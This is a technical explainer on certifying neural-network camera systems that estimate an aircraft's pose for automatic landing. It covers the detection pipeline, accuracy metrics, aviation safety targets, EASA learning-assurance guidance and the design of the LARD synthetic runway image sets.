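# Assuring neural vision systems for aircraft landing with structured synthetic image sets

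## How a camera and a neural network guide a landing

A vision-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from images taken by an onboard camera during the approach. It uses a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. The network locates the runway in each image, and the system uses the runway's position, size and shape in the image to compute the aircraft's distance from the runway, its height, and how far it is to one side. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated post by Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, compares this to how student pilots learn, before their first solo flight, to judge the approach from the look of the runway.

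Several companies and laboratories have built such systems, but showing that one is safe enough to rely on is harder, because the evidence has to cover runways, light and weather that the training images may not contain. Real approach images with an exact record of the aircraft's position are scarce. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, describe them as very difficult to obtain, so they built most of their open set of runway images from Google Earth. Developers now depend heavily on such synthetic images, which a virtual globe or a flight simulator renders from camera positions chosen in advance. How much these images can contribute to a safety argument depends on what the system has to measure and how accurately it has to measure it.

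### What existing landing aids leave open

Airliners can already land automatically, given the right equipment on the ground. The instrument landing system (ILS) transmits two signals from radio antennas near the runway. The aircraft's receiver uses the localizer signal to measure how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the glideslope signal to measure how far it is above or below the descent path. An autopilot steers to keep both deviations near zero. Flying the approach, landing and rolling out with no pilot input requires Category III, the most demanding grade of ILS, and few airports can justify the cost. By Acubed's count, Airbus aircraft operated out of nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 had any ILS and fewer than 100 had Category III. The count dates from the time of ATTOL, an Airbus project that began in 2018, so the exact numbers will have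 changed.

Category III has drawbacks even at airports that have paid for it. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can accept per hour, so airports reserve them for bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance and land from there. This suits a single pilot much less well than a crew of two, and they cite single-pilot airliners as a reason for wanting an aircraft that can land itself without slowing the airport down.

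Automatic landing by satellite navigation still requires some ground equipment. According to I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot*, a report on research at the Technical University of Munich, it needs a ground-based augmentation system, a station that supplies corrections to the satellite position. Satellite signals can also fail or suffer interference. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) present vision-based landing mainly as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable.

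A backup of this sort is most useful if it does not share the weaknesses of the system it backs up. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) describes an Airbus design in which the camera supplies a position that needs no ILS antennas and does not rely directly on satellites. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each sensor's reading by its stated uncertainty, combines this position with data from the other navigation sensors. The camera's acceptable error rate therefore depends partly on which of its errors can be caught using the other sensors.

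### What flies today

Regulators have also certified automatic landing for small aircraft, for emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated. The best-known system is Garmin's Autoland, which picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engine. Its guidance comes from satellites and radar. According to Twin & Turbine, Garmin first tried GPS alone for the last part of the approach, but the results varied with the day's signal, so it added a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground by radio echo. Autoland only chooses airports that have a GPS approach with lateral and vertical guidance to the runway, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. Plane & Pilot's *Garmin Autoland* lists an autopilot, autothrottle, radar altimeter and brake-by-wire among the required hardware. None of these articles describes a camera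 as part of the guidance.

Regulators are certifying autoland on more aircraft. *Emergency Autoland*, a safety page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers its certification on the Daher TBM 940, a single-engine turboprop. In September 2026 Pilatus announced that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the function on its PC-12 PRO. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system built into a Garmin flight deck that analyses weather, aircraft status and navigation data before it selects an airport. Based on the published descriptions, certified autoland remains vulnerable to the same satellite outages that motivate the use of a camera.

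Vision systems have a shorter record, mostly of demonstrations. In 2019 the Munich researchers and their partners automatically landed a DA42, a light twin-engined aircraft, using cameras and no ground-based aid. One of them, Martin Kügler, told AIN (2019) that automatic landing is necessary because automated cargo aircraft and electric air taxis are in development. Airbus ran ATTOL from 2018 and followed it with a series of demonstrators, the latest of which, Optimate, began in 2023 as an A350 cockpit on wheels. Acubed (2025) presented vision-based guidance for landing at dusk and at night, and real-time tests on the kind of computer that would go on board.

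In June 2026 Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris. The software analyses runway features in real time from onboard cameras. It is meant to provide an additional, independent source of position that could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment. Airbus (2026) calls the technology "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". Airbus has a commercial interest in overstating its progress, so this caution deserves some weight. The Spanish technology site Xataka adds that the exhibit explained the idea to visitors and involved no landing.

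### From image to position in three stages

The system has to estimate the aircraft's pose, which is its position and attitude relative to the runway, given as six numbers. Ducoffe and colleagues express the position as a distance along the runway's axis, a lateral angle and a vertical angle, and the attitude as yaw, pitch and roll. Most published designs compute the pose in three stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the LARD image set, took this layout from Daedalean, a Zurich company discussed in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the FAA. A separate prototype in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) has the same three stages.

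The first stage is a detector, a network that draws an upright rectangle, called a bounding box, around a runway in the image. A detector typically proposes far more boxes than there are runways, sometimes thousands, and gives each a confidence score. Simple post-processing deletes the lower-scoring of any two boxes that overlap heavily, then deletes every box that scores below a threshold. The system crops the image to the remaining box.

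In the second stage, another network takes the crop and outputs the pixel positions of keypoints, which are runway features whose real-world coordinates the system already has. These are usually the four corners. Cropping lets this network use its whole input for a runway that may fill a tiny part of the full picture, but it also makes the second stage depend on the first. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for the crop. It must contain the entire runway, since a pose from fewer than three visible corners is unreliable, and it must fit closely enough that resizing does not blur the corners.

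The third stage contains no learning. It solves what geometers call the Perspective-n-Point problem: given the surveyed positions of n points on the ground, their pixel positions in the image and the properties of the lens, find where the camera must have been. Writing $P_i$ for the surveyed position of corner $i$, $k_i$ for its predicted pixel position, and $\pi$ for the projection of a ground point into the image from a camera with attitude $R$ and position offset $t$, the solver looks for

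$$\min_{R,\,t} \sum_i \left\| k_i - \pi(R P_i + t) \right\|^2$$

Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, so there is a little redundancy. Three corners leave none.

This stage depends on matching the image correctly to the surveyed runway coordinates. Errors in the stored coordinates or the camera's calibration cause errors in the estimated position, as does confusing one runway with another. According to Bougacha and colleagues, 80% of commercial traffic is at airports with two or more runways. If the detector picks the parallel runway and the solver uses the coordinates of the intended one, the geometry can fit almost perfectly and still place the aircraft hundreds of metres to the side of its true position.

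Theau and Ducoffe, like Klushyn and colleagues, use one network that outputs the box and corners together, which saves computing time on board. Acubed's earlier network estimated runway distance and the two ILS-style deviations directly, without locating the corners first. The staged design has an advantage over direct estimation in a safety argument, because engineers can compare the corners with the image and verify the solver like any other numerical software.

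Late in the approach, the near end of the runway slides out of the bottom of the image, and a solver that depends on corners alone loses half its input. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, therefore trained a detector to output the runway's lines as well. It represents each as an infinite line, which stays usable when its endpoints are out of view. Their training set of 6,730 real approach images showed on average 3.4 of the 4 corners but 4.7 of the 5 lines. They measured accuracy only in the image, so it remains unknown how much the lines improve the computed position.

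### How researchers score a detector

Most published results concern the first stage and mainly use two measures. One is intersection over union (IoU), which compares a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Mean average precision (mAP) builds on intersection over union (IoU). The evaluator sets an IoU threshold, such as 0.5, and counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a real runway's box reaches that threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real runways that the detector found. As the evaluator adds boxes from the most to the least confident, recall rises while precision tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The "mean" is an average over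 kinds of object, so it has no effect when runways are the only kind. Researchers write mAP50 for a threshold of 0.5 and mAP50:95 for the average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

Neither measure shows whether the predicted box cuts off part of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues add intersection over area, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the area of the true box alone. It equals 1 only if the predicted box encloses the whole runway. They call a detection robust when it meets this condition and an IoU threshold.

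### What one pixel is worth

LARD 2.0 specifies images 1,024 pixels wide with a field of view of 60 degrees, taken between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold. That is enough to work out how finely the system has to measure. Half the image width, 512 pixels, corresponds to 30 degrees, so the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{512}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 887$$

An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A runway 45 m wide spans about 6.7 pixels at 6,000 m and about 40 at 1,000 m. If the system judges distance by this width alone, a one-pixel measurement error changes its estimate by roughly 900 m at the longer distance and 25 m at the shorter one.

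| True distance | Runway width in the image | Estimate if one pixel too wide | Estimate if one pixel too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 px | about 780 m too near | about 1,060 m too far |
| 3,000 m | 13.3 px | about 210 m too near | about 240 m too far |
| 1,000 m | 39.9 px | about 24 m too near | about 26 m too far |
| 280 m | 142.5 px | about 2 m too near | about 2 m too far |

The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an approach that starts six times as far out begins with about 36 times the error.

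Real pose estimation combines the runway's width with its apparent length and the angle at which its edges converge, which depends on the aircraft's height. A runway 3,000 m long, seen from 6,000 m out on a three-degree descent, covers about 16 pixels from near end to far end. Even with all this information, the errors are large. On 1,000 LARD 2.0 images, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of about 70 m, or 2.2% of the distance, when they gave the solver the true corner positions, and about 200 m, or 5.9%, when they used the corners their network predicted. The first figure is surprisingly high, since perfect corners should give a near-perfect position. Rounding and small mismatches between images and surveyed coordinates may explain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives a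 similar rule of thumb that corner errors above two pixels can cause position errors of hundreds of metres, mostly along the track.

Position errors do the least harm along the track. If the aircraft's heading is known from other instruments, one pixel of sideways error at 6,000 m is only about 7 m. An error in estimated distance mostly moves the computed position along the line of sight, so an estimate 800 m too near is also about 40 m too low, but the angle to the runway stays right. The distance error also shrinks as the aircraft descends, when it matters more. The tolerance for angular error is still small. Acubed considered an error of 0.1 degrees large because the whole glideslope range is only 0.7 degrees either way, and 0.1 degrees is about one and a half pixels with the camera in the example.

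The same arithmetic shows a weakness of mAP50. If a correct box around the distant runway shifts sideways by two pixels, the IoU falls to 0.54. mAP50 still counts the detection as correct, but the crop has lost almost a third of the runway's width. At 1,000 m, the same shift leaves an IoU of about 0.9. A high mAP50 therefore means that the detector finds runways, but it implies little about whether the later stages can measure anything from the crops.

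### One in a billion

Aviation regulators set safety targets according to how severe a failure's consequences would be. A catastrophic failure condition is a failure, or combination of failures, that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For large transport aircraft, the target is for any such condition to occur no more than once per billion flight hours on average ($10^{-9}$ per hour).

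The $10^{-9}$ figure comes from the advisory material to the certification rules for large aeroplanes. Regulators started from the historical record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which allows one system-caused accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, a number they admitted was arbitrary. Dividing $10^{-7}$ equally among them gives $10^{-9}$ for each. The industry has come fairly close to this target. Valentin and colleagues put fatal accident rates, over some forty million commercial flights a year, within one to two orders of magnitude of it.

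If a landing system gave the autopilot a false position with high confidence shortly before touchdown and nobody noticed, the failure could plausibly be classed as catastrophic. The target of once in a billion hours applies to that whole chain of events, not to the network alone. If an independent sensor or an alert pilot catches most of the network's errors, the network may err far more often than that. How much more often depends on how independent the check is.

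Software developers rely on a disciplined process rather than demonstrating $10^{-9}$ by counting failures. For airborne software, the standard DO-178C sets out that process. A developer breaks the system's requirements down until they are detailed enough for programmers to write code from, then traces every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code, and the developer must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. Valentin and colleagues stress that, under DO-178C, tests alone cannot show that errors are absent.

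A neural network can pass the checks in this scheme without satisfying their intent. The code that runs it is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and an engineer can easily trace it to requirements. A handful of images may execute nearly every line. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and no requirement explains their individual values. In the keypoint network that Valentin and colleagues built, even the small final layer that turns image features into four corner positions has about 1,500 weights, and the layers before it have vastly more. Treating the weights as configuration data would not help, because the developer would still have to specify the correct values. Nor can anyone break down "find the runway" into finer requirements that end in pixel values, which is why developers train a network.

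The remaining evidence is the network's performance on images held back from training. Valentin and colleagues argue that these results are not enough for an assurance case on their own, because a network that has learned what a runway looks like may score the same as one that relies on an accidental feature of the image set. Regulators have begun to draft rules that would require other evidence about the data and the training process, starting from the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which the system is designed to work.

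## The case for specifying the domain and the data

Engineers can specify which airports, distances, angles and lighting conditions a network's training images must cover, and then check that the images cover them, but they cannot write requirements for the weights learned from those images. EASA developed this approach with Daedalean. Researchers in Toulouse, mainly from Airbus, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, have since applied it to runway images. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives the reason for the approach: "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data" or from the training process.

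Supporters of this approach still test the network, but they argue that a test result means little until someone has stated which flights it applies to. If a detector finds the runway in 98% of test images, that figure is evidence about future approaches only when the test images resemble those approaches and the system stays off during approaches of any other kind. Learning assurance is the documented process by which a developer shows that the data, the training and the trained network meet their requirements. It keeps the logic of DO-178C but applies it to the data set instead of the code. The developer should be able to trace each requirement to images that satisfy it, and each image to a requirement that calls for it.

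### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean worked out the process in two joint projects, both called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ended in March 2020 and used a camera-based landing system as its example. The second ended in May 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains that the process adapts the V-shaped diagram that aerospace engineers use for development. Requirements run down the left arm of the V, from the aircraft to its components, and verification runs back up the right arm. CoDANN adds a second V for the steps that turn data into a trained network, which makes the diagram a W.

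For a runway detector, the steps would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the network, for example that its box must contain the whole runway.
2. They collect, label and process images to meet those requirements, and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Before any training, they fix the accuracy measures, the candidate network designs, the method for choosing between them, and the hardware and software to train on.
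4. They train the candidates on the training set and compare them on the validation set until they have one network to put forward.
5. They evaluate that network on the test set, to estimate its performance on unseen images and to record how it fails. The failures feed into the safety assessment of the whole system.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the training machine.
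7. They verify the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. A separate check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the original requirements. Verification of the complete system then follows, as for any other equipment.

The fourth step must not use the test set. Cima and colleagues correct the first report because its wording blurred the line between choosing a network and testing it. Suppose a team trains twenty networks, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test images. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 3.7% by chance alone. A team that picks the network with this score and reports it will overstate the network's reliability.

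The sixth step matters because developers often shrink a network to fit the onboard hardware, such as by storing its weights with fewer digits. The network tested in the fifth step then differs slightly from the one that flies. Much of the second project dealt with how to keep performance guarantees valid through this conversion.

These steps tell a developer what to show, but they do not specify how many airports are enough or how closely two distributions must agree. EASA has since overseen a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to identify concrete ways of complying. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) was still proposing processes for meeting EASA's objectives, using a collision-avoidance system as its example. The CoDANN report also carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation about any future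 certification, which matters because Daedalean hopes to sell certified systems.

### From landing geometry to image requirements

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), Cappi, Cohen and colleagues used the LARD images to carry out the data steps for a runway detector. They followed a draft of ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together.

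The starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, where it applies to an automated driving system as a whole. EASA applies it to the learned component, because that component's training data have to match the domain. Car developers usually describe the domain through scenarios. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes naming the parameters that define the domain and categorizing the data that a network can receive in operation. This method suits landing well because the aircraft's pose is described by only six numbers.

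Cappi and colleagues give a range for each of the six and use the term "generic landing approach cone" for the set of all positions and attitudes within those ranges. The equivalents in the last column follow by trigonometry.

| Parameter | Range | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 148 m to 5,556 m |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° descent | height of 213 m to 369 m at the far end |
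| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | up to about 390 m to either side at the far end |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | heading offset for a crosswind of about 24 knots at an airspeed of 140 knots |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | nose level to 8° down |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | shallow bank either way |

The cone is a proper engineering requirement because a short program can check whether a synthetic image lies inside it, using the exact pose that the generator records for each image.

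Precise ranges can still be wrong. The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the runway threshold, so an aircraft 148 m from it has already crossed the threshold, and its nose camera can no longer see the near corners. The pitch range, from level to eight degrees down, is also odd, because airliners usually approach with the nose slightly up. It would suit a camera tilted towards the ground better than the aircraft itself. Checking images against the table would catch neither problem. The draft standard therefore includes a separate validation step, in which the developer has to show that the domain and the data requirements are themselves correct and complete.

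The cone was also too broad for the detector, so Cappi and colleagues added three restrictions. The runway must have threshold stripes, which they call the piano. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. Another runway may appear in the image as long as the aircraft is outside its cone. The entire runway must also be visible. The detector's team has to negotiate such restrictions with the engineers responsible for the whole system, who may change the design or the operating conditions in response.

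The detector must draw a box that contains the complete runway with a margin of *x* pixels on each side. Cappi and colleagues do not specify *x*, and they leave deriving the requirements for each component out of scope. This is a serious gap because a safety target for the landing system can constrain the images only through numbers such as *x*.

So far the domain for the detector is still the infinite set of images that a camera could record while landing on a very large number of runways, which they call unexploitable. To make it usable, they first project the approach cone into the image. Two matrices convert a point $(X, Y, Z)$ on the ground into a pixel $(u, v)$:

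$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = K\,[R \mid t] \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & c_x \\ 0 & f & c_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The extrinsic matrix $[R \mid t]$ uses the aircraft's attitude and position to express the point in the camera's coordinates. The intrinsic matrix $K$ uses the focal length $f$ and the image centre $(c_x, c_y)$ to convert those coordinates into pixels. The factor $\lambda$ is the point's depth in front of the camera.

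The lateral angle and the yaw can add up to 14 degrees, which, at the LARD 2.0 camera's focal length of 887 pixels, puts the aiming point at most about 220 pixels to the left or right of the image centre. Before any roll, the vertical and pitch ranges keep it between about 60 pixels below the centre and 90 above. A ten-degree roll can move it up to another 40 pixels vertically. The aiming point therefore always falls in the middle part of the image, which is 1,024 pixels on each side. An engineer can use these limits to find faulty labels. However, a network trained only on the cone gets almost no examples of runways near the edge of the image.

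Other conditions are harder to translate. Weather might translate to a range of contrast and brightness, with a distribution that depends on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. The draft standard calls for a rationale for each such translation.

Next, Cappi and colleagues asked what a person relies on to recognise a runway. Primary concepts are features every runway must show, such as its four-sided shape, its clear edge against the surroundings and its main markings. Secondary concepts, such as taxiways, the control tower or tyre marks, support a detection, but the network must be able to detect a runway without them. Tertiary concepts, including the colour of nearby vegetation, should have no influence. If an explanation method shows that a network relies on a tertiary concept, its developers should change the training data or retrain the network. Quaternary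 concepts are features that rule a runway out, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway.

The paper notes that these lists depend on distance. With the LARD 2.0 camera, threshold stripes 30 m long span about a quarter of a pixel at three nautical miles, and reach a full pixel only at about 1.4 km. Over most of the cone, the detector can hardly use the marking that the domain requires every runway to have. A motorway and a runway also look most alike at long range, where the features that distinguish them are too small to see.

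### Which requirements the LARD images met

The last step turns the domain into data quality requirements. Cappi and colleagues selected four from the draft standard. Source suitability means that the data's origin fits their purpose, so synthetic images must be comparable to real camera images. Completeness means that the data cover the domain. Representativeness also requires each parameter to follow a specified distribution over its full range. Accuracy is how faithful and unambiguous the labels are.

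| Requirement | Check on LARD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Side-by-side pictures of real and synthetic approaches | Unverified; systematic comparison left to future work |
| Completeness | Plots of aircraft positions and a world map of airports | Training positions span the cone; test positions are sparser but varied |
| Representativeness | Training and test sets compared on runway position, box shape and box size | Similar distributions; few large boxes; real images off-centre |
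| Accuracy | Automatic projection of surveyed corners into the image | Met for synthetic images; real images can have hidden corners |

The other requirements depend on the unverified one. Labelling enough real images would have cost too much, so the study used Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. It then restricted the domain to clear daylight to suit the tool, although the process would normally define the domain first and then select a tool that covers it. Microsoft Flight Simulator was later added as a source, which removes the reason for the restriction, but the analysis covers only the clear-daylight domain.

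The evidence for completeness is better, though it rests on only three of the six parameters. A plot of positions cannot show whether the images also cover the combinations of position with yaw, pitch and roll. Splitting each of the six ranges into ten steps gives a million combinations for every runway, before accounting for season or light. Nobody will fill that grid, and according to the paper, trying to would do harm, because thousands of similar images of one runway make a network more likely to memorise it. But a set with only a few dozen images per runway may miss unusual attitudes.

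The definition of representativeness calls for a comparison with a specified distribution. Cappi and colleagues instead assumed that the test set represents the domain faithfully and compared the training set with it. The same generator produced most of both sets, so they would likely agree closely even if both differed from real approaches in the same way. The comparison was still useful. It showed that most boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which Cappi and colleagues consider enough for a person to detect a runway. It also showed that very large boxes are rare, so the network trains on few examples at close range, where errors matter most. In the real images, the runway sits slightly towards the bottom right, probably because of where the cameras stood in the cockpits.

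Distance was difficult to compare because the synthetic images come with the distance to the runway, while the real ones, taken from landing videos, have only the time left until touchdown. Time was used as a stand-in for distance, on the assumption that aircraft land at similar speeds.

This exercise still improves on an accuracy score alone. It revealed a shortage of close-range images, which a developer can correct before training, and it recorded that a comparison with real images was missing. It did not establish that a network trained on LARD would be safe, and the paper does not claim that it did.

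### Restricting the domain and switching off outside it

Haze, glare, snow on part of the runway, fresh asphalt, construction vehicles and dirt on the lens can occur in any combination. Cappi and colleagues accept that a list of such conditions "could be infinite depending on the level of details". They argue that developers should therefore restrict the domain to situations they can specify, and make sure that the system operates only there. They draw on ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving that separates the real conditions a vehicle may meet from the narrower domain for which its designers take responsibility. The designers must also ensure that the system switches off outside that domain.

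Aviation already restricts some systems to specified conditions. For example, crews do not use automatic landing systems in winds above a set limit. A restricted domain can also grow as evidence accumulates, much as adding a flight simulator made it possible to include bad weather and night.

However, the restriction to clear daylight makes the system much less useful, because that is when pilots can most easily land by eye. The rule about a single approach cone also limits its use. If two parallel runways are 230 m apart (roughly the spacing of the closest pair at San Francisco) and their aiming points are side by side, an aircraft lined up with one runway stays inside the four-degree cone of the other until it is about 3.3 km from the aiming point. The system would therefore have to stay off for the first 2.3 km of the approach. Most commercial traffic uses airports with more than one runway,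 though many of those runways are further apart or not parallel.

To switch the vision system off, the aircraft must also recognise that it has left the domain. It can use a clock and an airport database to check whether it is daytime and whether the runway has a piano. To check that it is inside the approach cone, it needs a position estimate that doesn't come from the camera system being checked. Satellite navigation could provide one, but a vision system meant as a backup has to work without it. Glare or a dirty lens may be detectable only from the image, so a second program has to judge whether the image resembles the training data. Cima and colleagues treat this check as a prerequisite for any guarantee about unseen data. The second program can also make mistakes, so it needs its own assurance.

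Some hazards fall within the written limits of the domain. For example, "clear daylight and no adverse weather" can describe low sun on a wet runway after a shower, or a runway with patches of old snow. A developer who thinks of these conditions can explicitly add them to the domain or exclude them. The draft standard has categories for outliers, edge cases and novelties, but these categories do not include examples of events that nobody has imagined.

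Finally, switching the vision system off is a weaker safeguard the more a design depends on the camera, because someone or something else must then take over. A crew of two in good visibility can continue by eye or climb away for another attempt. A single pilot under heavy workload has less capacity to do either, and an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated needs another way to land.

### Where the rules stand

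EASA is preparing formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Companies can therefore see the direction of the rules but have no final version to comply with.

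EASA's concept papers go further than the November proposal, but they are guidance. EASA (2026) released the third issue in June for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. A camera that only gives a pilot extra information would probably count as Level 1, assistance. If it steered the aircraft under a pilot's supervision, it would more likely be Level 2. A landing with an incapacitated pilot would come close to Level 3, and the November proposal does not cover that case.

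ED-324/ARP6983 would supply the detailed process. A 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. A supporting document is planned for June 2027, according to EUROCAE.

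The draft's first issue covers only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. If an undetected error by the landing network could by itself cause a crash, the network would need level A, and the standard would not apply. Existing guidelines let developers give one part of a system a lower level if an independent part, built to a higher level, would also have to fail. The first issue could therefore cover a landing network only if other equipment in the design catches its dangerous errors. SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a precaution because the technology is new.

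The FAA's published work consists mainly of research. Daedalean says its joint project with the agency, which included flight tests of its landing system, partly evaluated whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's library on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, predicts that the FAA and EASA will adapt existing standards and that manufacturers will seek approval for narrow applications first.

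No regulator appears to have certified a learned vision function for landing by early October 2026. A system that detects other aircraft may be certified sooner. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, had thought one might be certified early in 2026. EASA mentions no such approval in its September paper, which describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring. Traffic detection is an easier first case because a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window, while an autopilot that follows a false runway position will steer the aircraft towards it.

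## How runway image sets are generated and labelled

Developers of synthetic image sets first choose a list of aircraft poses. They then render an image from each pose in a virtual globe or flight simulator and compute where the runway's corners fall in it. They can check how well the poses cover the approach cone before rendering anything, and nobody has to draw labels by hand, whereas with real footage someone has to fly the approach first and then label whatever the camera recorded. But each computed label is only as accurate as the runway coordinates used to produce it, and correcting those coordinates became a large part of the work on LARD, the open set from Toulouse.

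### The first LARD set

The first version, from 2023, took all its synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, which renders camera flights over Google's satellite imagery. Ducoffe and colleagues recorded the geographic coordinates of each runway's four corners once, and a script projected them into every image of that runway. They drew the poses by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each range in the approach cone, so most lie close to an ideal approach. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, about 450 per runway. The synthetic test set has 2,221 images of 79 runways at 40 other airports.

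The real images came from landing videos without camera data, so the team had to mark the runway corners by hand and labelled only 103 images. A later record in the research-data catalogue EUDAT lists more than 1,800.

This version's main weaknesses were that it covered only single-runway airports and relied on Google's undisclosed image processing, which Ducoffe and colleagues warn may introduce biases.

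### A new cone in three segments

The Toulouse researchers released a second version, LARD v2, in 2025 and described it in a 2026 paper. Bougacha and colleagues restricted it to the approach itself, which they divided by distance into three segments. The limits on yaw and roll differ between segments because an aircraft may still be turning towards the runway at 5 km but should be nearly wings-level at 1 km.

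| Parameter | LARD v1 | LARD v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 m to 5,556 m from the aiming point | 280 m to 6,000 m before the threshold |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° beyond 2,500 m, then ±18.5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° from there to 2,500 m, then ±10° |
| Pitch | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |

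The new cone is tighter only in its lateral angle and at its near end, though Bougacha and colleagues describe it simply as tighter. Every other range is at least as wide as before. Five kilometres before the threshold, the new cone's cross-section is about 50% larger than the old one's, because the wider vertical range outweighs the narrower lateral one. The new near limit excludes aircraft that have already crossed the threshold, which the first cone wrongly included.

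The yaw limit seems to suit the camera's field of view, since the largest lateral angle and the largest yaw add up to 27 degrees and the camera covers 30 degrees to either side. A runway can therefore appear almost anywhere across the width of the image, and no longer only near the middle.

The pitch range is less certain. In slides for a 2025 conference, Bougacha and colleagues gave it with the opposite sign from the paper, from 5 degrees down to 15 degrees up. That would suit an airliner's usual nose-up attitude, but three sample poses in the slides have a camera tilt of 84 to 86 degrees. If 90 degrees means level, as it does in Google Earth, those cameras point about 4 to 6 degrees down, which agrees with the paper. Checking images against the cone requires knowing which sign is correct.

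### One list of poses, five image sources

Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with badly pixelated or otherwise poor satellite images. This left 260 airports with about 980 runways. Their sample file for Toulouse lists its two parallel strips as four runways (14L, 14R, 32L and 32R), one for each landing direction. If the total counts runways the same way, there are roughly 490 physical strips.

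Each runway has ten poses in each of the three segments, drawn at random with every value in a range equally likely. The poses are stored in a scenario file, a plain text file in YAML format. Its header gives the image size and field of view. Each entry gives a position and attitude, the target airport and runway, and a date and time.

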